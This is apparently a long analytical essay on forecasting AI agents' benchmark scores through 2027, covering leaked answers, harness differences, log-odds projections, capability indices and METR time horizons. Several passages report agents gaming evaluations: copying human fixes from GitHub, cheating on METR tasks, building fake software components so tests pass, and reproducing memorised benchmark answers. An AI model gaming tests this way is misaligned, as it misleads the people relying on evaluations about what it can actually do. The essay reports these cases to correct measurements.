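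METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure probably gives too low an estimate, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly, while counting it as success credits the model for exploiting flaws in the test. METR relied instead on the long-term trend and on other scores that OpenAI had shared, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals on software and research tasks. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions. A forecaster should leave the model out of the trend or include the whole range from 11.3 to more than 270 hours, rather than pick the figure that fits the trend best.

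Dan and colleagues report that, in logs of SWE-bench Pro runs, one leading model copied the human fix from GitHub on 351 tasks that it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model still solved 237 of those tasks, or about two thirds. Copying had therefore added 114 passes, or almost 16 percentage points on a benchmark of 731 tasks.

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* that the public version of SWE-bench Pro contained the projects' later history, including the fixes that models were asked to write, and that this raised scores by up to 6.9 points. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after it found models copying from these histories.

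The remedy is to remove the answers, cut off the agent's internet access and grade its work on a fresh copy of the files. Dan and colleagues do all three. The fresh copy matters because some agents that couldn't download a software component built a fake one, which would have passed if the tests had run on the agents' own machines. Runs with and without these precautions don't belong in the same series.

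### Leaked answers and training for the format

Blocking the internet doesn't help if the model learned the answers in training. OpenAI looked for signs of this by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their fixes. Given only the ID of one task, Gemini 3 Flash Preview reproduced text from the description and the exact code change. On SWE-bench Pro, the same procedure found fewer and milder cases, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

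Questions like these can prove that a leak happened, but not how much it raised the score. A private test set can be used to measure the increase if its tasks are similar to the public ones and have never been online. Suppose an agent passes 80% of 200 public tasks and 65% of 200 private ones. The standard error of the difference is about 4.4 points, so the 15-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

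The gap alone is weak evidence, because the private tasks might be harder. To check, the forecaster can test an older model whose training ended before the public tasks appeared. If that model scores 40% on the public set and 38% on the private set, difficulty explains little of the new model's gap, and the projection should start from 65%.

If no private test set is available, new tasks can also show whether leaked tasks inflated a score. Dan and colleagues mention SWE-bench-Live and SWE-rebench, which keep collecting recent bug reports for this purpose. Tasks that appeared after a model was trained can't have leaked into its training data, but they may leak into the next model's.

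Training aimed at a benchmark's format is harder to detect. A company can train a model on thousands of tasks that have the same layout and kind of test as the benchmark without using any of its answers. The model may then do equally well on the private set, because those tasks have the same layout too. A private set can expose this only if it tests the same skill in another form, such as bug reports in an unfamiliar programming language or code changes that a project's maintainers review. If the score stays about the same, the forecast can cover that kind of work in general. If it drops sharply, the forecast should cover only tasks that look like the benchmark's.

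### Different harnesses and budgets

Scores belong on the same curve only if the tests used the same conditions. Suppose the best agent scores 60% in January and 65% in July, both under a strict time limit. The following January, a new agent scores 78% without the limit, but it would have scored 70% with it. With the limit, the best score rose by five points in each half-year. The published scores would show a gain of 13 points in the second half-year, and a forecaster would wrongly conclude that progress had accelerated.

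Gupta and colleagues found that removing the time and memory limits on Terminal-Bench 2 raised success rates by roughly 5–10%. Most companies publish scores from runs with these limits, but the published scores for the Qwen models come from runs without them.

The harness matters less for some recent models than it did for earlier ones. Dan and colleagues ran three openly available models in three harnesses each on the repaired SWE-bench Pro. The gap between the best and worst harness was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3 and 1.7 for Kimi K3, but 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three. The small gaps may not carry over to other benchmarks, since GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 had almost no room left to improve on this one. Although Kimi K3 scored about the same in every harness, it used 1.3 million tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) per solved task in one and 2.6 million in another.

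Agents with the same success rate can also differ in cost. Dong and colleagues could price four of the agents tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0, and found that the median cost of a run ranged from $0.44 to $2.47. If a new agent matches an old record at a fifth of the cost, the curve of best scores stays flat even though agents have become more useful, so cost needs to be plotted separately.

The safest approach is to use scores from one organisation that tests every model in the same way, as CAIS does in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. These scores may be lower than the companies' own, because a company can choose the harness that suits its model best. If there is no cap on cost and any harness is allowed, the company's score is the right one for deciding whether agents have reached 80% today, but the uniform scores are still better for estimating how fast agents are improving.

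When the testing conditions change, the forecaster should start a new series and join it to the old one only if several models have scores under both. New tasks also require a new series. In January 2026, METR expanded its time-horizon suite from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the horizons of earlier models. It attributed the changes mainly to the new tasks and random variation between runs, and to a lesser extent to new testing software. Forecasters shouldn't plot values from the old and new suites on one curve, even for the same models.

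### Correcting a score of 80%

Suppose that an agent scores 80% on a benchmark of 100 tasks, and an audit finds that no agent can pass ten of them honestly. The corrected score is the agent's success rate on the 90 sound tasks, which depends on how it did on the other ten:

| Assumption about the ten broken tasks | Sound tasks passed | Corrected score | Log-odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The agent failed all ten | 80 of 90 | 88.9% | 2.08 |
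| The agent passed all ten through leaks or cheating | 70 of 90 | 77.8% | 1.25 |

The agent reaches the 80% threshold under one assumption but not the other. The two results differ by 0.83 in log-odds, which is between five and six months of progress at the rate SWE-bench Verified's best scores rose between August 2024 and August 2025 (about 0.15 a month).

For a reported score S, a share b of broken tasks and a pass rate q on those tasks, the corrected score is

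(S − bq) / (1 − b)

With S = 80% and b = 10%, the agent clears the bar if it passed no more than eight of the ten broken tasks. Results for individual tasks give q, the share of broken tasks it passed. If nobody has published them, we have to estimate q roughly from a similar case. GPT-5.2 solved 31 nearly impossible tasks on SWE-bench Verified. If all 31 were among the roughly 82 flawed tasks, its q was about 38%. With the same q, the corrected score here would be about 85%.

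A high q should also lower confidence in the other passes. An agent that passed all ten broken tasks from memory probably also remembered some of the sound ones, so even 77.8% would overstate its pass rate on new tasks.

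## Projecting scores a year ahead

A corrected score shows how well agents perform today. To estimate how well they will perform in a year, a forecaster draws a straight line through past results and extends it. Those results can be scores on one benchmark, values of an index that combines many benchmarks, or the lengths of the tasks that agents can finish. The hard parts are finding a quantity that rises in a straight line and deciding how steep the line is.

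### One benchmark's own curve

A straight line through rising percentages eventually passes 100%, so forecasters convert the scores to log-odds, extend a line through those values and convert the result back. A log-odds value of L corresponds to a success rate of 1 / (1 + e^(−L)).

On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4o scored 33.2% in August 2024, which is −0.70 in log-odds, and GPT-5 scored 74.9% a year later, which is 1.09. The log-odds therefore rose by 1.79 in 12 months, or about 0.15 a month. Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025, about 3.6 months after GPT-5. Continuing at the same rate would give log-odds of 1.09 + 0.15 × 3.6 = 1.63 by then, or a score of about 84%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9%.

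OpenAI cited that score in February 2026, but dating it to February makes progress over the winter look slower than it was. By release date, log-odds rose by 0.10 a month up to November and by 0.23 a month from then until June 2026. The February date gives rates of 0.06 and 0.38, a much sharper slowdown and rebound.

The same line reaches 93% in June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0%. So a line through only two points was about three percentage points too high after 3.6 months and two too low after ten. Some of this accuracy is luck. If GPT-5 had failed the 23 tasks excluded from its score, the line would start from 71.5% and predict 80% for November, which is almost exactly right, but 91% for June, which is about four points too low.

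Some benchmark tasks are broken, which is a reason to add a ceiling to the projection. If no agent can score above c, then ln(p / (c − p)) should rise in a straight line, growing without limit as the score p approaches c. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified implied a ceiling of about 84%. With that ceiling, projecting from the two August scores gives 79% for November, closer to the real score than the 84% projected without a ceiling. For June, it gives 82.5%, more than 12 points too low.

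Nobody could have made this exact projection in August 2025, because the audit came later, but it shows how a ceiling can mislead. A ceiling improves the forecast only if agents can't pass the broken tasks, and on both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro the best scores went above the apparent limit. It makes sense to run the projection with and without the ceiling. If the results differ widely, that is a reason to check which tasks agents are passing.

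A slope from one benchmark doesn't carry over to another. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or 0.32 a month in log-odds, more than twice the rate on SWE-bench Verified. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 19 months at the Verified rate and less than nine at the Pro rate. The method therefore requires at least two scores from the benchmark being forecast, measured under the same test conditions and preferably in the middle of the range.

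Scores near zero are almost useless for projection. A score of exactly zero has a log-odds of minus infinity, so a trend line can't start there. One pass in 100 tasks is little better, because the true success rate could plausibly be from about 0.03% to 5.4%. If log-odds rise by 0.15 a month, an agent at the top of that range would reach 80% in a little over two years, and one at the bottom would need more than five. The slope is just as uncertain. If next year's agent passes three tasks instead of one, its log-odds will have risen by 1.1, with a standard error of about 1.2, so the forecaster couldn't tell rapid progress from none.

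### A common scale for models and benchmarks

When a benchmark has too few useful scores to show its own trend, a forecaster can use the trend from other benchmarks. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into a single estimate of a model's capability. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) trace the index to 2025 work by Ho and colleagues and place it within item-response theory, a branch of statistics that jointly estimates the ability of exam candidates and the difficulty of exam questions.

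The basic formula is

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's capability, b is the benchmark's difficulty and a is a slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability moves past that point. Models don't all have to take the same tests. If some models have taken both an old benchmark and a new one, their results show how much harder the new one is, and that links it to every other model that took the old one.

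The zero point and unit size are arbitrary. When Epoch AI built a separate mathematics index in this way, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 130 and GPT-5's to 150 to make the numbers comparable with the ECI.

Suppose a new benchmark has results from two models. One has an ECI of 157 and scores 20%, and the other has an ECI of 165 and scores 40%. Their log-odds are −1.39 and −0.41, so the slope is 0.98 / 8, or about 0.12 per ECI point. At that slope, a model would need an ECI of about 168 to score 50%.

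The last input is how fast the best models move up the scale. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives two estimates. Epoch AI's is 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's, from its internal version of the index, is 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At 14 points a year, the better model in the example would move from 165 to 179 in a year, and its benchmark score would rise from 40% to 79%, just short of the 80% bar. At 16.4 points a year, its score would reach 83% and clear the bar.

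If only one model has taken the benchmark, the forecaster has to guess the slope. On SWE-bench Verified, a slope of 0.15 a month equals about 0.13 per ECI point when the index rises by 14 points a year, so 0.12 is a reasonable guess for similar coding tasks. Halving the slope would cut the example's projected score from 79% to 61%.

Scores on benchmarks that allow lucky guesses need to be adjusted before they are projected. For the machine-learning problems in WeirdML V2, Epoch AI subtracted the score expected from guessing, then divided the result by the ceiling minus that same guessing score. On a test with four options per question and a ceiling of 95%, a raw score of 60% becomes (60 − 25) / (95 − 25), or 50%.

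The common scale also allows a forecast from a score of zero, whereas the benchmark's own curve gives no estimate. If a model with an ECI of 165 fails all 100 tasks, its true success rate is probably below 3%. With a slope of 0.12 per point, the 50% mark would then be at least 28 points away, or two years at 14 points a year. A steeper slope would lower this bound.

The method's weakness is that it describes a model's ability with a single number. Companies can improve their models much faster at some kinds of work than at others, and scores on a benchmark that tests neglected work will fall behind the projection, as they did on WeirdML V2 when the ECI sped up. Epoch AI warns that the measures on which it found faster progress are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. For other kinds of work, a forecaster should lower the projection, or at least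 check that past scores on the benchmark have kept pace with the index.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon uses the time a skilled person needs to complete a task instead of an abstract difficulty score. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed on the task.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, software engineers typically make about four timed attempts at each of the 228 tasks in the current public set, Time Horizon 1.1, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable measurement, often because too few people succeeded, and took an expert's figure instead. Agents then attempt each task several times, and METR fits a curve for each agent:

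ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here p is the agent's success rate on tasks that take a person t minutes. The log-odds of success are α for a one-minute task and fall by β each time the task length doubles. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2^(α/β) minutes. METR then plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

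For example, METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for a 50% success rate and 25 minutes for 80%, according to a LessWrong comment by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. The longer time is 5.5 times the shorter, or about 2.5 doublings, and the log-odds of success fall by 1.39 between them, so β is about 0.57 per doubling. An eight-hour task is another 1.8 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so GPT-5's expected success rate on such tasks is about 26%.

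Moving the horizon forward a year gives a projected success rate for tasks of any length. The calculation below starts from GPT-5 and assumes that β stays the same:

| Doubling time | Growth in the horizon over 12 months | New 50% horizon | Success rate on eight-hour tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 7.5 hours | 49% |
| 4 months | 8 times | 18 hours | 66% |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 23 hours | 70% |

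A doubling time of seven months is close to the average from 2019 to 2025. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months for METR's original chart. The last row assumes the horizon grows tenfold in a year. Its horizon is three times as long as the first row's, but its success rate on eight-hour tasks is only 21 percentage points higher and still below 80%. A headline about a 23-hour horizon could easily lead readers to think the agent does better than that on eight-hour tasks.

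The common scale gives similar growth rates. Naam reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon has doubled with each gain of about five ECI points. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months and grow sevenfold in a year. At OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year, it would double every 3.7 months and grow almost tenfold. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, since both measures rely heavily on coding tasks and on many of the same models.

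Time Horizon 1.1 is also running out of tasks that are hard enough. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR's public chart on that set ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so a forecast for December 2027 based on the chart has to extend 19 months past its last point. On 20 November 2026, METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Its full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including some that depend on judgement, where models did worse than on coding. METR found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

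### Errors in the curve and in the human times

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this by fitting a curve with no preset shape to data for 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time and rises almost steadily with each doubling outside that range. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

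So some of the growth in horizons while models were crossing that flat stretch took little extra ability. The leading agents are now well past it, which is reassuring about projections that start from recent models but a reason for caution about trends that include older ones. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but their version predicted held-out results better than METR's.

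The formula also links the predicted success rates on short and long tasks. METR acknowledged in its January note that getting better at very long tasks can lower an agent's 80% horizon. Extra successes on long tasks flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve implies more failures on short tasks, even if the agent did as well on them as before. A projection for an 80% success rate should therefore use results on tasks of the relevant length where enough exist.

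The human times are uncertain too. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people from its own circles. If these people were unusually fast or slow, every horizon would be wrong. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such errors matter in a reanalysis published on 29 November. METR's calculation treats each task's human time as exact and ignores failed human attempts. The reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through to the horizons and the doubling time:

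| Change to the analysis | Effect |
| --- | --- |
| Include uncertainty in the human times | confidence intervals for horizons 14% wider |
| Count failed human attempts | horizons 28–47% longer |
| Assume a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people | horizons up to 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Any of the variations tested | doubling time changes by less than 10% |

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. If everyone METR timed were twice as fast as a typical professional, the horizons of GPT-5 and Claude Mythos would both be half as long as they should be, but the ratio between them would be the same. Witkin's objection therefore weakens claims about what agents can do today much more than it weakens estimates of how fast they are improving.

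The level still matters for a forecast with a fixed date. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at a doubling time of four months it moves the date at which agents reach a given task length by almost five months. ErnestScribbler also describes an error that could change the slope of the trend, but couldn't test for it without more data from METR. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger engineers, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short. METR would then have underestimated the newest models' horizons by more than the older ones', and the true doubling time would be shorter than estimated.

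Errors in the statistical model can also change the slope of the trend line. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting one such error had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. At a four-month doubling time, a 20% reduction equals about six weeks of progress. METR expects its results to become more sensitive to modeling choices as agents pass nearly all of the tasks.

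### Choosing the slope

A forecaster who accepts all the measurements still has to decide which past period's trend to extend. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes making this choice in January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours. Extending the 2019–2025 trend gave a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. If the horizon instead doubled every four months, it would grow from five hours in late November 2025 to about 48 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra thought that progress might have sped up but wasn't sure, and settled on 24 hours.

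Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. The slow trend gave 6.4 hours for that date and the fast one 7.7. The estimate was above both, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and included both projections, so the result hardly helped to decide between the trends. Cotra raised her expectations anyway, and said she didn't take the exact number literally.

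More elaborate curves have the same problem. The forum post *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models of progress to the Time Horizon 1.1 results. All four fit the past data about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Epoch AI had the same difficulty when it compared eight curves, including a hyperbolic one, which rises to infinity on a particular date. The record was too short for a longer-range main test, so Epoch AI judged the curves mainly by their predictions six months ahead, which is half as far as a forecast for the end of 2027 has to reach.

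The best evidence for a steeper slope comes from METR's assessment, published in early November 2026, of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR had 11 weeks of access to internal test scores, training data and staff. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors.) METR concluded that Anthropic's progress on easily measured tasks was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Progress on Anthropic's internal capability index was an estimated 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

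The estimate depends on whether the newest models show a faster trend or a single jump. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off gain. Allowing for that, he finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. A jump raises only the starting point for 2027, while a faster trend also raises the gain during the year.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit Ord's reading, but argues that Anthropic's unreleased models rule it out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR had scores for three internal models that were better than any public one. That is enough to make a simple jump less likely, but three related models from one company can't establish a new long-term rate.

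METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. Outsiders can't check this figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, including much of the evidence that METR found most convincing. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it, according to the assessment's summary (reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

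Naam reports a competing explanation from the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for a large part of the speed-up. They don't settle how much AI itself contributed. METR agrees that Anthropic is using more computing power but, according to Rodriguez, doesn't think this caused the speed-up.

Over one year, the two explanations for the acceleration lead to similar forecasts unless spending growth changes. If the cause is spending, the acceleration should last as long as spending keeps growing at the recent pace. If the cause is AI research assistants, progress could speed up further as they improve, even if spending stays flat. METR looked for shortages of computing power, data and ideas and found none likely to slow progress within a year, though it wasn't confident. Rodriguez adds that Anthropic, in its filing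 to sell shares to the public, says it is now making two years of progress in one. Anthropic has the best data on the question, but it also has a reason to impress investors.

The frontier's slope is the relevant one for forecasting which tasks agents will solve, because the forecast can use the best model from any company. One company can speed up without the frontier doing so. METR found that Anthropic's speed-up looked smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past, which would make sense if Anthropic had been catching up. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only 1.2 times Epoch AI's 14.

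The table below applies different slopes to three invented benchmarks, on which the best agents now score 5%, 20% and 40%. All three benchmarks have the slope of 0.12 per ECI point from the earlier example. The last two rows apply the Anthropic multipliers to the whole frontier, though neither METR nor Ord claims the multipliers apply that broadly.

| ECI points gained in a year | Basis | From 5% | From 20% | From 40% |
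| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 14 | Epoch AI's trend | 23% | 58% | 79% |
| 16.4 | OpenAI's internal version | 28% | 65% | 83% |
| 19.6 | 1.4 times Epoch AI's trend | 37% | 73% | 88% |
| 26.6 | 1.9 times Epoch AI's trend | 58% | 87% | 95% |

The benchmark where agents now score 5% stays below the 80% bar in every row. On benchmarks like these, the choice of slope determines whether agents reach 80% only if they now score between about 13% and 42%. A reasonable central estimate of the slope is 14 to 16 points a year, and about 20 is a serious possibility. A slope of 27 would require whichever company is ahead to keep up the fastest pace estimated for Anthropic.

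### A check against real research work

Companies have begun to publish how often agents succeed at the work of company staff, so forecasters can test whether agents improve as quickly on that work as on benchmarks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that, between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. In log-odds, these are gains of 0.15 and 0.18 a month, about the same as on SWE-bench Verified between August 2024 and August 2025. If the log-odds kept rising at these rates, both success rates would pass 80% by October 2027.

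That date is unreliable because each line has only two points, seven months apart, and OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents as the models improved. The averages also combine very different kinds of work. Agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models.

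Naam draws a much more pessimistic conclusion from the same kind of data. He estimates that the 80% horizon, the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time, is only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Projections from the ECI and METR's chart give horizons 41 and 33 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than such projections imply.

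The 80% horizon can grow slowly while success on longer tasks grows quickly. Fitting METR's formula to OpenAI's two groups of tasks, with each group placed at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two groups are too few for a precise fit, but they show fairly clearly that agents got much better at long tasks while still failing a fair number of short ones.

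Naam is right that a benchmark horizon of several hours is a poor guide to the length of task an agent can take over in a real workplace. His figures are weaker evidence that progress on a fixed set of multi-hour tasks is slow. To predict when agents will pass 80% of the tasks in such a set, forecasters should project the success rate on those tasks directly and use the horizon as a cross-check.

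### Pauses and unreleased models

These projections assume that companies keep training and releasing models at the recent pace. thezvi points out in *Quickly, There's No Time* that AI companies or governments could agree to slow or pause development, which would delay the projected gains. A forecaster can account for a pause by subtracting the lost months from the projection period. If a three-month pause stopped all progress, the ECI would rise by 10.5 points in a year instead of 14, and the invented benchmark that starts at 40% would end at 71% instead of 79%. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon would grow almost fivefold instead of eightfold.

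A real pause would probably delay progress by less than that. Researchers can keep testing ideas and preparing data while a large training run is on hold, then use what they learned in the next model. A company that stops releasing models but keeps training them may not slow down internally at all.

Anthropic's internal scores show what its researchers can already build, but a forecast limited to public releases has to add the delay before an equally good model is released. If that delay stays constant, public scores rise as fast as internal ones, only later. If it grows from three months to six over the coming year, because companies spend longer on safety tests or withhold their strongest models, public models will make only nine months of progress in those twelve.

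## Tasks that can be checked automatically

By the end of 2027, agents are most likely to solve tasks whose results a computer can check. For example, a computer can test whether code works or check that a web form contains the right entries. These checks speed up progress both during training and while the agent is working.

### How an automatic check speeds progress

A company training a coding agent can use automated tests to decide which attempts to reward. Nobody has to read the code, so the company can run as many attempts as its computing power allows. Training a model to write business plans is harder because a person or another model has to judge every plan, and the model being trained may learn to get high scores from the judge without writing better plans.

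An agent can use automatic checks during a task to find and fix its mistakes, so a mistake slows the attempt but doesn't ruin it. In SWE-bench, the agent can't see the tests that decide its score, but it can run the project's existing tests and write its own.

Automatic checking also makes it useful to try a task many times. If an agent proves a theorem on 5% of independent tries, it has a better than 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 100, and a proof checker can pick out the correct proof. Without the checker, the user would have to choose a proof at random and would still have only a 5% chance of getting a correct one. The gain is smaller in practice because agents tend to repeat their mistakes. An agent that can run the checker itself can test many proofs within a single attempt, so it benefits even when only one attempt is allowed.

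Epoch AI found that progress sped up in programming and mathematics but not on WeirdML V2, which fits this explanation. WeirdML is also scored automatically, but it allows only five submissions, so a model has little opportunity to test its work and retry. Automatic checks probably help most when the agent can use them often.

### Scores in November 2026 and where they lead

The table below projects six benchmarks at the same rate. If the ECI rises by 14 points a year and each point adds 0.12 to a benchmark's log-odds, the log-odds rise by 0.14 a month. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November 2026, a little under 14 months before the deadline, so the log-odds would rise by about 1.9 in that time. That would take a benchmark from 37% to 80%. At half the rate, a benchmark would have to start at about 60% to reach 80%.

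Most of the scores come from a comparison that Anthropic published alongside Fable 5.2, and Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* reprints that comparison. The Terminal-Bench 4.0 and OSWorld 2.1 scores come from Anthropic's system card, which describes the model's tests, and thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* lists them. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2, so the best scores may now be higher.

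| Benchmark | Kind of task | Score in November 2026 | End of 2027 at 0.14 a month | End of 2027 at half that rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | scientific computing | 74.6% (Fable 5.2) | 95% | 88% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | software engineering | 69.9% (Fable 5.2) | 94% | 86% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | command-line work | 67.6% (Fable 5.2) | 93% | 84% |
| OSWorld 2.1, full completion | operating a desktop | 55% (Fable 5.2) | 89% | 76% |
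| AutomationBench | office work across several apps | 53.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 89% | 75% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | code changes fit to merge | 49.1% (Fable 5.2) | 87% | 72% |

All six pass 80% at the common rate, and the top three pass it even at half that rate. The figure of 0.12 per ECI point fits coding benchmarks, so the projections for desktop and office work are less certain.

### Coding and terminal work

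Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the repaired version of SWE-bench Pro, so agents have already solved this kind of bug-fixing task unless memorized fixes greatly inflated that score. On the original version, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder credits the higher score to Claude Fable 5, from June 2026.

FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the AI company Cognition, sets a stricter standard by testing whether a change is good enough to merge into a real open-source project, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). Fable 5.2 scores 49.1%. NewsBricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* reports 32.4% for Fable 5.1, which came out ten weeks earlier. That is a gain of 0.31 in log-odds per month.

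The best score from any company rose much more slowly. GPT-6 Astra, released in the same week as Fable 5.1, scores 42.8%, so the best score gained only about 0.12 a month, and Anthropic spent much of the ten weeks catching up. At that rate, the best score on FrontierCode would be about 82% at the end of 2027, just above the threshold.

FrontierSWE v2 shows the same pattern. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports a rise from 56.3% to 69.9% between the two Fable models, but Astra had already reached 65.5%. Because FrontierSWE starts from a higher score, the top result would still pass 80% around May 2027 at the frontier's slower rate of improvement.

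Spending more per task doesn't seem to help much on FrontierCode. Franzen reports that Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task with its effort setting at High and $44.70 at Max, but it scored lower at Max than at the cheaper Xhigh setting. Higher scores will therefore have to come from better models, or from harnesses that use the extra effort better.

Terminal-Bench tasks cover a wider range of command-line work, such as speeding up a financial calculation. On version 4.0, Claude Fable 5 scored 42.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%, according to Fame Systems' *Claude Fable 5.1 Tops the Benchmarks but Stays Expensive* (2026). Opus 5.5 reached 66.4% later in September, and Fable 5.2 reached 67.6% in November. From June to November, the log-odds of the score rose by 0.21 a month, and at that rate the score would pass 80% in February 2027.

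The 1.2-point gain from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2 could mean that progress is slowing, but it is very weak evidence. Terminal-Bench 3.0 had 74 tasks, and the developers removed eight for version 4.0. If they added none, each of the remaining 66 tasks is worth about 1.5 points, so the gain is less than one task. If progress did continue at that pace, the score would be about 77% at the end of 2027.

Changes to the benchmark are a bigger problem for the forecast. GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in May 2026. Version 3.0 then introduced harder tasks, and the best score at launch was 34.4%. Version 4.0 fixed 19 tasks and set an eight-hour time limit, which the best models rarely or never reach. Fable 5 scored 33.8% on version 3.0 and 42.0% on version 4.0, a rise of about eight points that came from the new version and perhaps also from differences in how Anthropic ran the test.

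Terminal-Bench's developers now plan to keep adding and removing tasks, and they remove any that all the latest models solve every time. Suppose an agent passes 53 of 66 tasks, or 80%, and the developers then drop 20 of the ones it passed. Its score falls to 72% even though its ability hasn't changed. A forecast about Terminal-Bench should therefore name the version, and someone has to keep running that version until the deadline. Refusals could also hold scores down, since they cause many of the remaining errors on version 4.0.

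Scores on Terminal-Bench-Science, which covers scientific research workflows, have risen fastest. Fable 5 scored 24.7% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% five months later, a gain of 0.44 a month in log-odds. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra ahead of all other models on this benchmark, which is outside evidence that the lead is still changing hands. The main doubt is about the benchmark itself, because users have had little time to find broken tasks in version 0.1.

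### Computer use and web research

In a computer-use task, the agent looks at the screen and operates the mouse and keyboard. One example in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* is filling in Form 1040, the US income tax return. A program can check such work by comparing the finished form with the correct entries.

Scores for computer use depend heavily on whether partial credit counts. In June 2026, the best agent fully completed 20.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, but that score includes partial credit, so the two results aren't comparable. OpenAI scored the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at 65.7% under the same rule as Astra. Astra took about 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for Sol.

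Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 89% on OSWorld 2.1 with partial credit but fully completed only 55% of the tasks. If both figures cover the same tasks, it earned an average of about three quarters of the credit on those it failed. Only full completion counts towards the 80% bar, so the forecast should start from 55%.

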